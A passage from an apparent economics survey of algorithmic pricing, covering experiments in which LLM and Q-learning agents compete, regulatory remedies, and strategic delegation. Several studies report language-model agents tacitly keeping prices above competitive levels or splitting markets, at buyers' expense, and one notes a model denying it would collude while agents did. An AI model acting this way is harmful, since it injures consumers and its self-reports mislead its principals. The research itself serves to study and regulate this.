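which means that δ must be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. The temptation is much smaller than with prices, but so is the punishment. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general formula. If a seller earns π_c per period while prices stay high, π_d in the period when it cuts, and π\* per period of competition, the smallest sufficient discount factor is

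(π_d − π_c)/(π_d − π\*)

The threat behind a grim trigger is credible, unlike the Stackelberg follower's threat to flood the market, because both sellers charging 10 is itself an equilibrium. But the threat works only if there is no known last period. If both sellers know which period is the last, nothing deters a price cut in that period. Since both will cut then regardless of what happened earlier, nothing deters a cut in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

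Extra sellers make restraint harder. With n sellers sharing the monopoly profit, undercutting raises a seller's profit n-fold, and the required discount factor rises to 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 9/10 for ten. Poor information also makes restraint harder. If demand fluctuates so that a seller notices its rival's extra output only half the time, the required discount factor in the quantity game rises from 9/17 to 9/13, or about 0.69, by Keppo and colleagues' formula.

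The same reasoning applies to any price between 10 and 70. If two sellers share the market at 40, or at 15, either can almost double its profit for one period by undercutting the other, but it then loses all later profit, so the threshold is again 1/2. Sufficiently patient sellers can therefore sustain any price from 10 to 70, and charging 10 in every period is still an equilibrium however patient they are. Bichler and colleagues call this "an existence theory, not a selection theory". It establishes which prices can last, but only experiments can show which ones a given pair of programs will reach.

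### Programs that learn prices from scratch

The best-known early experiment used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had such programs compete in the logit market from the previous section, where the competitive benchmark for two sellers is 1.47 and the joint monopoly price is 1.93. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices, so it could find itself in 225 situations. For each price in each situation it kept a score, and after every period it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

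new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation)

Here α, which controls how quickly new experience replaces old, was 0.15, and δ was 0.95. The programs often tried random prices at first and gradually settled on the ones with the highest scores.

In theory, sellers this patient can easily sustain the monopoly price. For every 100 potential buyers, each seller earns 33.8 when both charge 1.93 and 22.3 when both charge 1.47. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price for one period earns at most 41.2, by charging 1.66, so the formula gives a threshold of only 0.39.

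Calvano and colleagues found that the programs consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both returned to their earlier prices over the next few periods. The researchers interpreted the second program's cut as punishment and the return to earlier prices as renewed cooperation.

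Critics doubted that real sellers would use such programs. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names two main barriers: training is long and costly, and competitors can easily exploit the trained program. A recent replication trained each pair of programs for two million periods, which would take 228 years at one price change an hour. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that no evidence shows Q-learning is widely used in pricing. Language models avoid the training problem because they can set plausible prices from the first day.

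### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues put language models into the same market. In the main experiment of their paper (last revised in August 2026), two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 compete for 300 periods. Each agent is given its own cost and a price above which nobody will buy, but not the demand formula, and its instructions don't reveal that its competitor is a program. Before setting a price, it reads both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with plans and insights it wrote for itself the period before. In tests with a single seller, the agent found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with these notes but in only 6 of 12 without them.

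The researchers compared two prompts. Both make long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The profitability prompt then repeats that the agent should not undermine profit. The undercutting prompt instead allows risky experiments and mentions that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentions cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

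In 21 runs with each prompt, both produced supracompetitive prices. With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, about halfway from the competitive benchmark to the monopoly price. The profitability prompt led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the monopoly maximum. When asked, agents with either prompt answered 20 times out of 20 that a lower price usually sells more. The sentence about selling more therefore gave the agents no new information, but it seems to have changed what they paid attention to. A shop owner could easily write either prompt without realising that it affects how strongly the agent competes.

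The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of about 88,000 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. Since a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choices, Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affected prices. They reset completed runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its insights, and let it choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered the price by 0.038. Both tests deleted the insights, so the deletion alone can't explain why the prices moved in opposite directions.

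The test shows that fear of a price war can raise prices, but the increase of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The effect was larger for agents with the undercutting prompt (0.058) than for those with the profitability prompt (0.020). Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that the profitability prompt already makes agents wary of price wars, even when they don't mention price wars in their notes. That is plausible, but agents that already charge high prices may also have less room to raise them.

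Instructions about patience had mixed effects. When Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at about 1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Keppo and colleagues instead gave a numerical discount factor to agents running on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons in text before answering. Pairs with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at 1.80, while those with a factor of zero settled at the competitive price. The two results are compatible because an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, but the threshold in this market is only 0.39, so a rational seller with such a mild preference has no reason to undercut.

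The effect persists in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profitability prompt on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price over 21 runs was 1.79, and the median was 1.72.

| Agents | Average price | Distance from competitive to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt (Fish and colleagues) | 1.69 | 48% |
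| GPT-4, undercutting prompt with a preference for early profit (Fish and colleagues) | 1.69 | 47% |
| GPT-5.2, profitability prompt (Fish and colleagues) | 1.79 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version, discount factor 0.95 (Keppo and colleagues) | 1.80 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version, discount factor 0 (Keppo and colleagues) | 1.47 | 0% |

### What the agent sees

Bichler and colleagues tested language-model agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the market where the cheaper seller makes all the sales and most standard learning programs end up pricing near cost. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, and no buyer will pay more than 0.36.

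The researchers connected the model to the market in two ways. In the first, which closely followed Fish and colleagues, the agent set a price every period after reading a period-by-period record that included the rival's prices. In the second, the agent decided only every 25 or 50 periods. It read a summary of how each of 21 possible prices had performed for it, without the rival's prices, and assigned each price a probability. Software then drew prices from those probabilities until the next decision.

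Agents with the period-by-period record kept prices high against copies of themselves, and buyers received 15% of the gains from trade. Agents with the summary drove prices down almost to cost, and buyers received 95%. Both groups used the same model, so the difference can't be a fixed trait of the model. The wording of the prompt doesn't explain it either, because the agents that decided every 50 periods had the same profit-focused instructions as the agents that kept prices high.

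To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed the period-by-period version step by step in the logit market. Their index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the joint monopoly price, and each figure is an average of five runs.

| Change to the period-by-period version | Price index |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.97 |
| Agent chooses one of 21 prices | 1.09 |
| Agent assigns probabilities to 21 prices | 1.07 |
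| Rival's prices hidden | 0.56 |
| History summarised | 0.53 |
| History summarised and rival's prices hidden | 0.31 |
| The same, with probabilities | 0.24 |
| The same, with probabilities and a decision every 50 periods | 0.14 |

Changing what the agent could see lowered prices, but changing only the form of its answer did not. Runs with the rival's prices hidden still ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, and even the last version stayed somewhat above the competitive price. Shortening the record to five periods did not lower prices either, so how the history is organised seems to matter more than its length.

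The agents' notes changed along with their prices. When agents had a full record and could see rival prices, at least 96% of their notes discussed the rival, for example how it might react to a price cut. When they had only a summary and could not see rival prices, at most 6% did, and the agents wrote mainly about which prices had sold well. This fits the theory that retaliation requires sellers to observe each other. A simpler explanation is that an agent shown a table of its own results treats pricing as a search problem and rarely considers a rival.

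A long-run goal does not by itself produce high prices. Proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that maximises total reward over time, moved towards the competitive price in five of its seven pairings with standard learning programs. By contrast, two copies of the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, with the full record, charged an average of 0.29 at the end of a single run, well above the cost of 0.10. A regulator who inspected only the prompt and the underlying model would miss the features that made the largest difference in these experiments.

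### The dispute over the word "collusion"

Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" broadly, following the economist Ibrahim Abada and colleagues, to mean any case in which learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes without a human designing them to do so. Under this definition, a high price is sufficient evidence of collusion.

Under a stricter definition, whether high prices count as collusion depends on what keeps them high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a distinction between genuine collusion, where rewards and punishments keep prices high, and spurious collusion, where the algorithms have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains how spurious collusion can arise. A program that has always earned well at high prices may learn to charge them in every situation, even after a rival cuts its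 price. The program appears cooperative until a competitor discovers that it can undercut without risk.

The drop and recovery that Calvano and colleagues observed appeared to rule this out. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested that interpretation on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs, which they trained and then froze to prevent further learning. They easily reproduced the original pattern. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 92% of pairs the seller that made the cut lost money overall as a result.

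However, the rival's price also fell in 960 pairs when the researchers forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level. A punishment scheme can respond to any departure from the agreed path, so this alone doesn't rule out punishment. But in about nine pairs out of ten, the frozen programs returned to the same price pattern from all 225 possible situations, so in those pairs the recovery would have followed any disturbance.

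Two further tests by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are more damaging. They first calculated each program's best response to its partner's frozen strategy, allowing for all the partner's future reactions. Switching to this response raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. So the programs deterred a seller from cutting its price once and then returning to its previous strategy, but they did not deter undercutting in general. When the researchers paired programs from different training runs, prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on an index like the one above, which suggests that the high prices depended on the two programs having learned together.

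These results concern programs that look up prices in a small table. In a check on five pairs, longer training narrowed the gain from the best response to 10.4%. The evidence on punishment is less direct for language models. Fish and colleagues found that when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent with the profitability prompt charged about 1 cent less in the next period, and some of the reduction lasted into later periods. Prices are strategic complements in this market, so a seller that simply chose its best response to the rival's last price would also cut its price, by about 4 cents. The agent's reduction is therefore weak evidence of punishment, though Fish and colleagues consider it consistent with reward and punishment. The inserted sentences are better evidence that agents act to avoid retaliation, but they don't show that the retaliation would be severe enough to make undercutting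 unprofitable.

Sellers may be able to keep prices high without threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that deploying an algorithm is itself a form of commitment. In a Stackelberg version of the logit market, commitment can raise prices. If one seller commits to a price of 1.64, its rival earns the most by charging about 1.55, so no threat is needed to keep it there. For every 100 potential buyers, the first seller then earns 23.7 and the second 29.5, compared with 22.3 each at the competitive benchmark.

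Bichler and colleagues speak of "price regimes" rather than "collusion" because collusion has a specific meaning in competition law. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the law focuses on explicit agreements, which leaves tacit collusion legal. Bichler and colleagues also don't claim that the high-price regimes are equilibria, since that would require checking whether a seller could gain by deviating. Keppo and colleagues are less concerned with how high prices arise, arguing that they hurt consumers whatever process produces them.

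The cause of high prices affects which remedy will work. If high prices depend on a particular pair of programs, replacing or retraining one of them could bring prices down, at least until the new pair learns to coordinate. If they come from a general tendency of language models to avoid price wars, a new pair may behave just like the old one. Asking the model is unlikely to settle the question. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not. A merchant could believe that answer in good faith and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high.

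### Prices in real markets

Pricing software was common well before language models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* summarises a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. In local duopolies, margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. If the software had only helped each station judge demand better, a lone adopter should have gained too. This suggests that the higher margins came from how the programs interacted, but it doesn't show whether punishment, commitment or poor learning was responsible. The paper also cites a study of Amazon that found repricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion.

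Fish and colleagues cite work by Jonathan Adams and others on a wider set of firms, which found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups have grown faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence of tacit collusion than the petrol data, because the software may also have helped firms charge each customer closer to the most that customer would pay, and firms already gaining market power may have been more likely to adopt it. Direct evidence on language models is even scarcer. Keppo and colleagues note that firms began using them for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist.

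## Markets with quantities, mixed AI models and human rivals

In most of the experiments above, copies of the same language model set prices against each other. In real markets, some firms choose quantities instead, competitors may buy AI models from different companies, and people still set many prices.

### Splitting a market

In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two LLM agents compete as firms in a Cournot market with two goods, A and B. The price of each good was 100 minus half the quantity on sale. One firm could make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. Each agent read the results of the past 15 rounds and its own notes, and didn't know that the game would end after 50 rounds.

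At the one-shot equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the good it produces at lower cost and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for 63.3, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost good, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800. A firm that then entered the other's market would gain only 200, because its costs are higher there and its rival already sells 60 units. By the formula from the previous section, a discount factor of 0.36 is enough to sustain the split, compared with 0.53 for two sellers who restrict output of a single good.

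In a representative run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the agents split the market completely, and consumer surplus fell to 73% of its equilibrium level. An agent that had left a market never went back. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents expected retaliation, but an agent might also stay out because it had settled into making the good that cost it less to produce. They did not force an agent to re-enter to see how the other would respond.

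Specialisation also doesn't always raise prices. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in the original 2024 experiments often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If both firms do this in opposite goods, 85 units of each good reach the market and the price is 57.5. This is lower than the equilibrium price, so buyers are better off even though each good has almost a single supplier.

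### Holding back output

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) studies agents that all sell the same good. Each period, an agent chooses how much to produce and how much to invest, up to a cap, in lowering its production cost. In nine runs with two GPT-4 agents, output fell to as little as half the equilibrium quantity. Average prices ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the equilibrium price, and some prices passed 200%. The abstract gives the peak as "up to 200% above" the equilibrium level, which would be triple the equilibrium price, but the results show a peak of about double.

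Firms in this market have an unusually strong incentive to limit output together. The price is 100 divided by the total quantity, so buyers spend 100 however much is on sale. Two firms acting together could always gain by producing less, because their costs would fall while their revenue stayed the same. At the equilibrium, each firm makes 50 units and earns 20. If both make 25, each earns 32.5, and a firm that then switched to its best response of about 46 units would earn only 36.8. Most real buyers would eventually stop buying as the price rose, which limits how much sellers can gain by cutting output.

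Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents held back on purpose. GPT-4 found the equilibrium in all three runs against a rival that always played its equilibrium strategy, and in all three against one that played a best response to the previous period. This is fairly persuasive, though three runs are few. They also note that the agents invested close to the optimal amount, but this was easy because the best investment was always the maximum allowed. In their simulations, best-responding firms quickly returned to the equilibrium from any point the agents had reached, but this doesn't show that the agents could have found it themselves. None of these tests checked whether rivals would punish a firm that expanded.

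Yao and colleagues had two Gemini agents play a ten-round Cournot game in which the equilibrium quantity is 5 each and the joint payoff is highest at 3.75 each. Both agents began at 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75, which raised each one's payoff from 25 to 28.1. The researchers then made one agent produce 5.625. The other responded with 5, and returned to 3.75 after its rival cut back to 2.5. The agents also held back less towards the end of the game, when there was little future cooperation left to protect.

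This looks much more like reward and punishment than the behaviour in the other Cournot experiments. But the agents may have been prompted to behave this way, as they were in the same study's network game. When agents were told only to seek the highest total payoff over many rounds, they changed their quantities slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. Cooperation also broke down in larger groups where agents saw only the total quantity, even though an agent needs only that total to work out its own payoff.

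### Sellers that differ

Two studies of pricing in the logit market seem to conflict on whether differences between sellers protect buyers. Keppo and colleagues began with two identical, patient agents running on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, then changed one of them. They ran each pairing ten times.

| Second seller | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 1.80 | 22% |
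| Smaller model, with 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |
| Values only the current period's profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| Cannot see the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |

The effects of patience and data fit the theory of repeated games described earlier. In one run with unequal data, the informed seller settled on a price of 1.55, while the other, which could not see this lower price, stayed at 1.60.

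With the newer GPT-5-mini, the same differences lowered prices but did not make the market competitive. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price of 1.93. The average was 2.00 when one agent was impatient and 2.09 when one had less data. For every 100 potential buyers, a price of 2.31 earns each seller 23.9, only slightly more than the 22.3 earned at the competitive price.

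*Who Leads and Who Collects* tests markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. All the agents had the same goal, instructions and information. On an index where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the joint monopoly profit, markets where all four sellers used the same model averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. The GPT agents' profits were low because their average price was 2.62, so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that many buyers left.

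Mixing models raised profits in some markets and lowered them in others:

| Models in the market | Profit index | Average of those models' own markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The average across all mixed markets, including those that paired GPT with one other model, was 0.31, compared with 0.40 for single-model markets. This difference was not statistically significant. The drop in the market with all four models was significant, but the effects for individual pairs were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

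Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini agent started at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 periods, and then both models almost stopped adjusting. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. Inertia therefore seems to have done more than any threat of retaliation to keep prices high. DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 while the Gemini agents beside them charged 1.85, and DeepSeek made more profit although Gemini had kept the price up.

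The two studies' results differ mainly because they changed different things. Keppo and colleagues got their largest effects from language models by giving one seller less reason to cooperate or less ability to monitor its rival. *Who Leads and Who Collects* changed only the model, not the incentives or information. The results agree on the closest comparison, since Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a large model with a smaller one hardly affected the price. In both studies, a seller that kept changing its price (the Q-learning program in one, GPT-5 nano in the other) stopped most markets from settling.

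They also used different baselines. Keppo and colleagues started with a pair that already kept prices high, which left more room for prices to fall than to rise. *Who Leads and Who Collects* compares each mixture with the average of its parts, so a mixture can come out higher than its baseline. For buyers, it matters more whether sellers have the same data and planning horizon than whether they use the same brand of model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also reports that, in the two-good market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, pairs of models from different companies specialised about as much as pairs of the same model.

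### People and pricing algorithms

People can learn to keep prices high with an algorithm as well as with each other. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) had people play hundreds of rounds against a learning program. In rounds 400 to 600, the program's median profit was 70.30 and its human rival's was 64.80. Full collusion would give each side 69.00. In an earlier experiment with the same market, pairs of people reached 68.53, but they took about 800 rounds to start colluding, compared with about 400 for a person and the program.

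The outcome can be different when people decide whether to use an algorithm. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, recruited 300 participants for a Bertrand game. Two sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, production cost nothing, and 60 simulated buyers paid up to 4 for a unit from the cheaper seller. Each participant played five games against changing opponents. Each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted 20 rounds on average.

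The algorithm was a Q-learning program that the researchers had trained in advance and then frozen. It charges 4 as long as both sellers charged 4 in the last round. If either charged anything else, it charges 1 until both have charged 1 in the same round, and then returns to 4. A seller that undercuts it by charging 3 earns 180, then 30 in the punishment round, for a total of 210, which is less than the 240 it would have earned by charging 4 in both rounds.

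One group of participants set all prices themselves. A second could delegate all pricing to the algorithm for a whole game, and a third could receive its recommendations and override them. The second and third groups saw how the algorithm had performed in an earlier experiment and practised against it, but they were not told whether their rival was using it. Participants who could delegate guessed this fairly well. On average, they put the chance that their rival had delegated at 81% when the rival had done so and 38% otherwise. In the recommendation group, the averages were 59% and 46%.

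In the first game, full delegation raised the average market price to about 3.2, compared with 2.5 when people set every price. By the fifth game the order had reversed:

| Participants' options | Average market price in the fifth game |
|---|---|
| Set all prices themselves | 3.1 |
| Could delegate fully | 2.7 |
| Could receive recommendations | 2.2 |

Part of the reason is that the algorithm guarantees high prices only if both sellers use it. About half of the participants who could delegate fully did so, which put the algorithm on both sides in only about a quarter of markets after the first game. Many more people accepted recommendations, but they could still undercut. After a price cut, the algorithm recommended a punishment price of 1 and then a return to 4. Participants tended to lower their prices as recommended but often failed to raise them again. Meanwhile, people without the algorithm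 got better at keeping prices high from one game to the next.

Normann and colleagues note that earlier experiments, including one by Werner (2024) with the same algorithm, found that algorithms can raise prices in markets with people. In those experiments, the researchers decided who would use the algorithm. Predictions based on every firm adopting an algorithm may therefore overstate the harm, although firms might learn to use algorithms better over months than participants did in one session.

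The algorithms in these experiments were not language models, and a person might find a language model easier to exploit. Normann and colleagues' algorithm always retaliates when a rival undercuts it, so undercutting it loses money. Once prices had settled, the Gemini and Claude agents in *Who Leads and Who Collects* usually didn't retaliate, so a human competitor might profit by staying a few cents below them.

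### Which remedies work

Monitoring with fines has the most experimental support of the remedies tested so far, but the evidence concerns how firms divide a market more than what buyers pay. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared it with a written ban in the two-good market, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. They ran 90 games each with no rules, with a prompt that prohibited collusion and market division, and with monitoring and fines.

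Under enforcement, a program checks the public market data for signs of collusion. A firm that keeps showing them moves from a warning to a fine and then to suspension, and it can regain good standing by changing its behaviour. Each agent reads a notice of its status every round. The design follows a simple condition for deterrence:

chance of detection × penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion

With the costs used by Lin and colleagues, splitting the market earns each firm about 356 more per round than the equilibrium does. If the program detects the split half the time, the penalty has to be at least 711 for each round of collusion to offset that gain.

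Severe collusion occurred in 50% of games without rules and 5.6% of those with enforcement, while the written ban brought no reliable improvement. The large fall under enforcement doesn't establish that buyers paid less, because the researchers' scale measures how far firms specialise and how concentrated each market is. The split of 80 and 5 units described earlier would count as severe, even though it gives buyers a lower price than the equilibrium does.

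Keppo and colleagues had much more success with a written instruction to avoid tacit collusion. When they gave it to patient GPT-5-mini agents, the average price over five runs fell from 2.31 to 1.04, just above the cost of 1. The results may differ because it is clear what the instruction requires of a pricing agent, whereas a firm that makes the good it produces most cheaply may not seem to be colluding. GPT-5-mini also seems prone to extremes, since agents that valued only current profit charged 1.05 without any ban. A seller has little reason to add an instruction that removes nearly all its profit, and Keppo and colleagues doubt that regulators could check whether a seller had added it.

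Adding sellers also brings prices closer to the competitive level, but by less than Keppo and colleagues report. They put prices 11% above that level with four sellers and 3% above it with five, but they measure both against the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. The competitive price falls as sellers enter, so the correct figures are about 23% and 15%. The table uses the competitive price for each number of sellers.

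| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Distance from competitive to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

Adding a third seller raised prices to the full monopoly level. With five sellers, prices had not settled after 1,000 periods. The figure of 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in each run, so typical prices were probably higher.

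Deshpande and Jacobson tested whether regulating only the largest firms would be enough. Their market had five firms with shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. When GPT-4 agents ran all five, average prices were 12% to 32% above the equilibrium. The four larger firms held back output, while the smallest expanded and earned more than twice its equilibrium profit. The researchers then replaced the largest firm, or the two largest, with programs that always played a best response to the previous period. Prices fell towards the equilibrium with one such firm and nearly reached it with two, though each version had only three runs.

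A best-responding firm makes it unprofitable for its rivals to cut output. In the running Cournot example, if one seller cuts its output from 40 units to 30, a best-responding rival expands to 45, and the first seller's profit falls from 1,600 to 1,350. To enforce a rule requiring a firm to best-respond, a regulator would have to know demand and the firm's costs well enough to calculate the best response.

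The rule, which is meant to restore competition, could also backfire in markets where firms set prices. A seller that knows its rival will always play a best response can act as a Stackelberg leader. As earlier sections showed, such a leader lowers the price in the running quantity market but raises both sellers' prices in the logit market, so buyers there would pay more.

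## Delegation: how instructing an agent changes the game

In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, people could delegate pricing to an algorithm, but the researchers had already fixed how it would behave. Someone who uses an LLM agent also chooses its objective. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites experiments by Imas and colleagues in which the results of delegated negotiations varied substantially from one principal to another.

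A principal may gain by giving an agent an objective different from the principal's own, because rivals respond to the agent's objective. John Vickers's 1985 paper *Delegation and the theory of the firm* illustrates this with a monopolist that faces a possible newcomer. Once the newcomer has entered, the monopolist earns more by sharing the market than by fighting, so a newcomer who expects this will enter. But if everyone knows that the monopolist's manager would rather fight, the newcomer stays out and the monopolist keeps its profit.

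### A bonus for selling more

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, applied this idea to rivals who choose quantities. Suppose one owner in the running market hires a manager and adds a bonus of z per unit sold to the manager's objective, which is otherwise the firm's profit:

manager's objective = (120 + z − q₁ − q₂) × q₁

The manager now acts as if each unit cost z less to make. If the other firm maximises plain profit, the two firms settle at

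q₁ = 40 + 2z/3

q₂ = 40 − z/3

With a bonus of 30, the first firm sells 60 units and the second sells 30. The owner earns the Stackelberg leader's profit of 1,800 instead of the Cournot profit of 1,600, although both firms still choose their quantities simultaneously. The instruction to the manager acts as the commitment, and in the model it costs the owner nothing, because the owner can lower the manager's fixed salary to offset the bonus. For a software agent, the bonus would just be a line in its instructions.

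The other owner can do the same. Each owner's best bonus is 30 minus a quarter of the rival's bonus, so both pay 24 at equilibrium. Each firm then produces 48 units, the price falls to 34, and each owner earns 1,152. The table shows the owners' profits when each can pay either no bonus or 24.

| | B pays no bonus | B pays a bonus of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays no bonus** | 1,600, 1,600 | 1,024, 1,792 |
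| **A pays a bonus of 24** | 1,792, 1,024 | 1,152, 1,152 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the owners. An owner could avoid it by telling the manager to produce a fixed quantity of 40, which no rival's bonus can influence. But Fershtman and Judd argue that owners hire managers to react to conditions the owners can't foresee, and a fixed quantity would prevent that. People use most AI agents for the same reason.

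When firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, owners want their managers to be less aggressive, because a higher price leads the rival to charge more too. Fershtman and Judd prove this for linear demand, and the same holds in the logit market from earlier sections. If both owners tell their pricing agents that a unit costs about 1.19 when it actually costs 1, both agents charge 1.64 instead of 1.47. Each owner then earns 28.6 instead of 22.3 per 100 potential buyers, at the buyers' expense.

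### When the rival can't see the instruction

A bonus works only if the rival knows about it and trusts that it will stay in place. Suppose both managers produce 48 units because each knows about the other's bonus. If one owner secretly cancels the bonus, that owner's manager produces 36 units and the owner earns 1,296 instead of 1,152. A rival who suspects this has no reason to cut output in response to the bonus. Fershtman and Judd therefore assume that managers know each other's contracts and that owners rarely change them. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) found that under standard assumptions, contracts that rivals can't see leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged.

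Visibly hiring an agent may reveal something about the agent's instructions, even if the contract is secret. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, give a bargaining example. One player offers the other either $1 or $5, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. A responder who bargains in person would accept $1. But if the responder pays to hire an agent under a secret contract, the first player may reason that nobody would pay for an agent who accepts $1, and so offer $5.

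This inference is weaker for AI agents. A shopper may use one just to save time, so a seller who notices the agent learns little about how tough its instructions are.

People also don't always give way as the theory predicts. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004), 72 students played owners and managers in a half-scale version of the running market. Each owner chose between a plain profit contract and one with the equilibrium bonus, and both managers saw the choices. Owners chose the bonus only 16% to 27% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. Paying it brought them little advantage, because managers without a bonus produced much more than predicted when their rival had one. However, *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) describes a 2016 experiment in which owners did encourage aggressive behaviour,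 by paying managers less when competitors earned more.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

Simple learning programs give way more readily than the students did. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each enter a private fact, such as a production cost, into a program that then plays many rounds for them. The programs minimise regret, which means that over time each does almost as well as if it had always played the single action that was best in hindsight. In a Cournot market with linear demand, the programs' average quantities approach the Nash equilibrium for the costs their users entered.

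A user can earn more by misreporting costs to their own agent. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, the price is 1 minus the total quantity and each unit costs 1/2. If both users are honest, each earns 1/36. If one stays honest, the other can earn 1/32 by reporting a cost of 3/8. At the equilibrium between the users, both report 2/5 and each earns only 1/50. Multiplying these profits by 57,600 gives the 1,600, 1,800 and 1,152 of the running market, because understating a cost has the same effect on an agent as a sales bonus.

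In this setting, a false report can work even if nobody sees it. The other user's agent reacts to the quantities it observes, so the report only has to stay in place long enough to affect what that agent learns.

Restricting the costs that users can report can limit the damage. Kolumbus and Nisan, for example, don't allow reported costs below zero. In the running example, a bonus of 24 would correspond to a reported cost of −14, so both users would report zero instead. Each would produce 43⅓ units and earn about 1,444, which is less than with honest reports but more than with unrestricted bonuses.

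Misreporting doesn't always hurt the users. In the Cournot game, a firm with low enough costs can raise its profit by understating them so far that its rival stops producing. In games like matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, either user may gain by misreporting if the other is honest. When both misreport at equilibrium, each earns the same as if both had reported honestly. In some other games, misreporting leaves both users better off.

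In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users of learning agents also gain by misreporting in second-price auctions. The highest bidder in these auctions wins but pays only the second-highest bid, which normally makes honest bidding the best choice. LLM agents may react differently, since they can reason about a rival's motives and, unlike the learning agents, may decide to retaliate.

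### Faithful agents can still fail together

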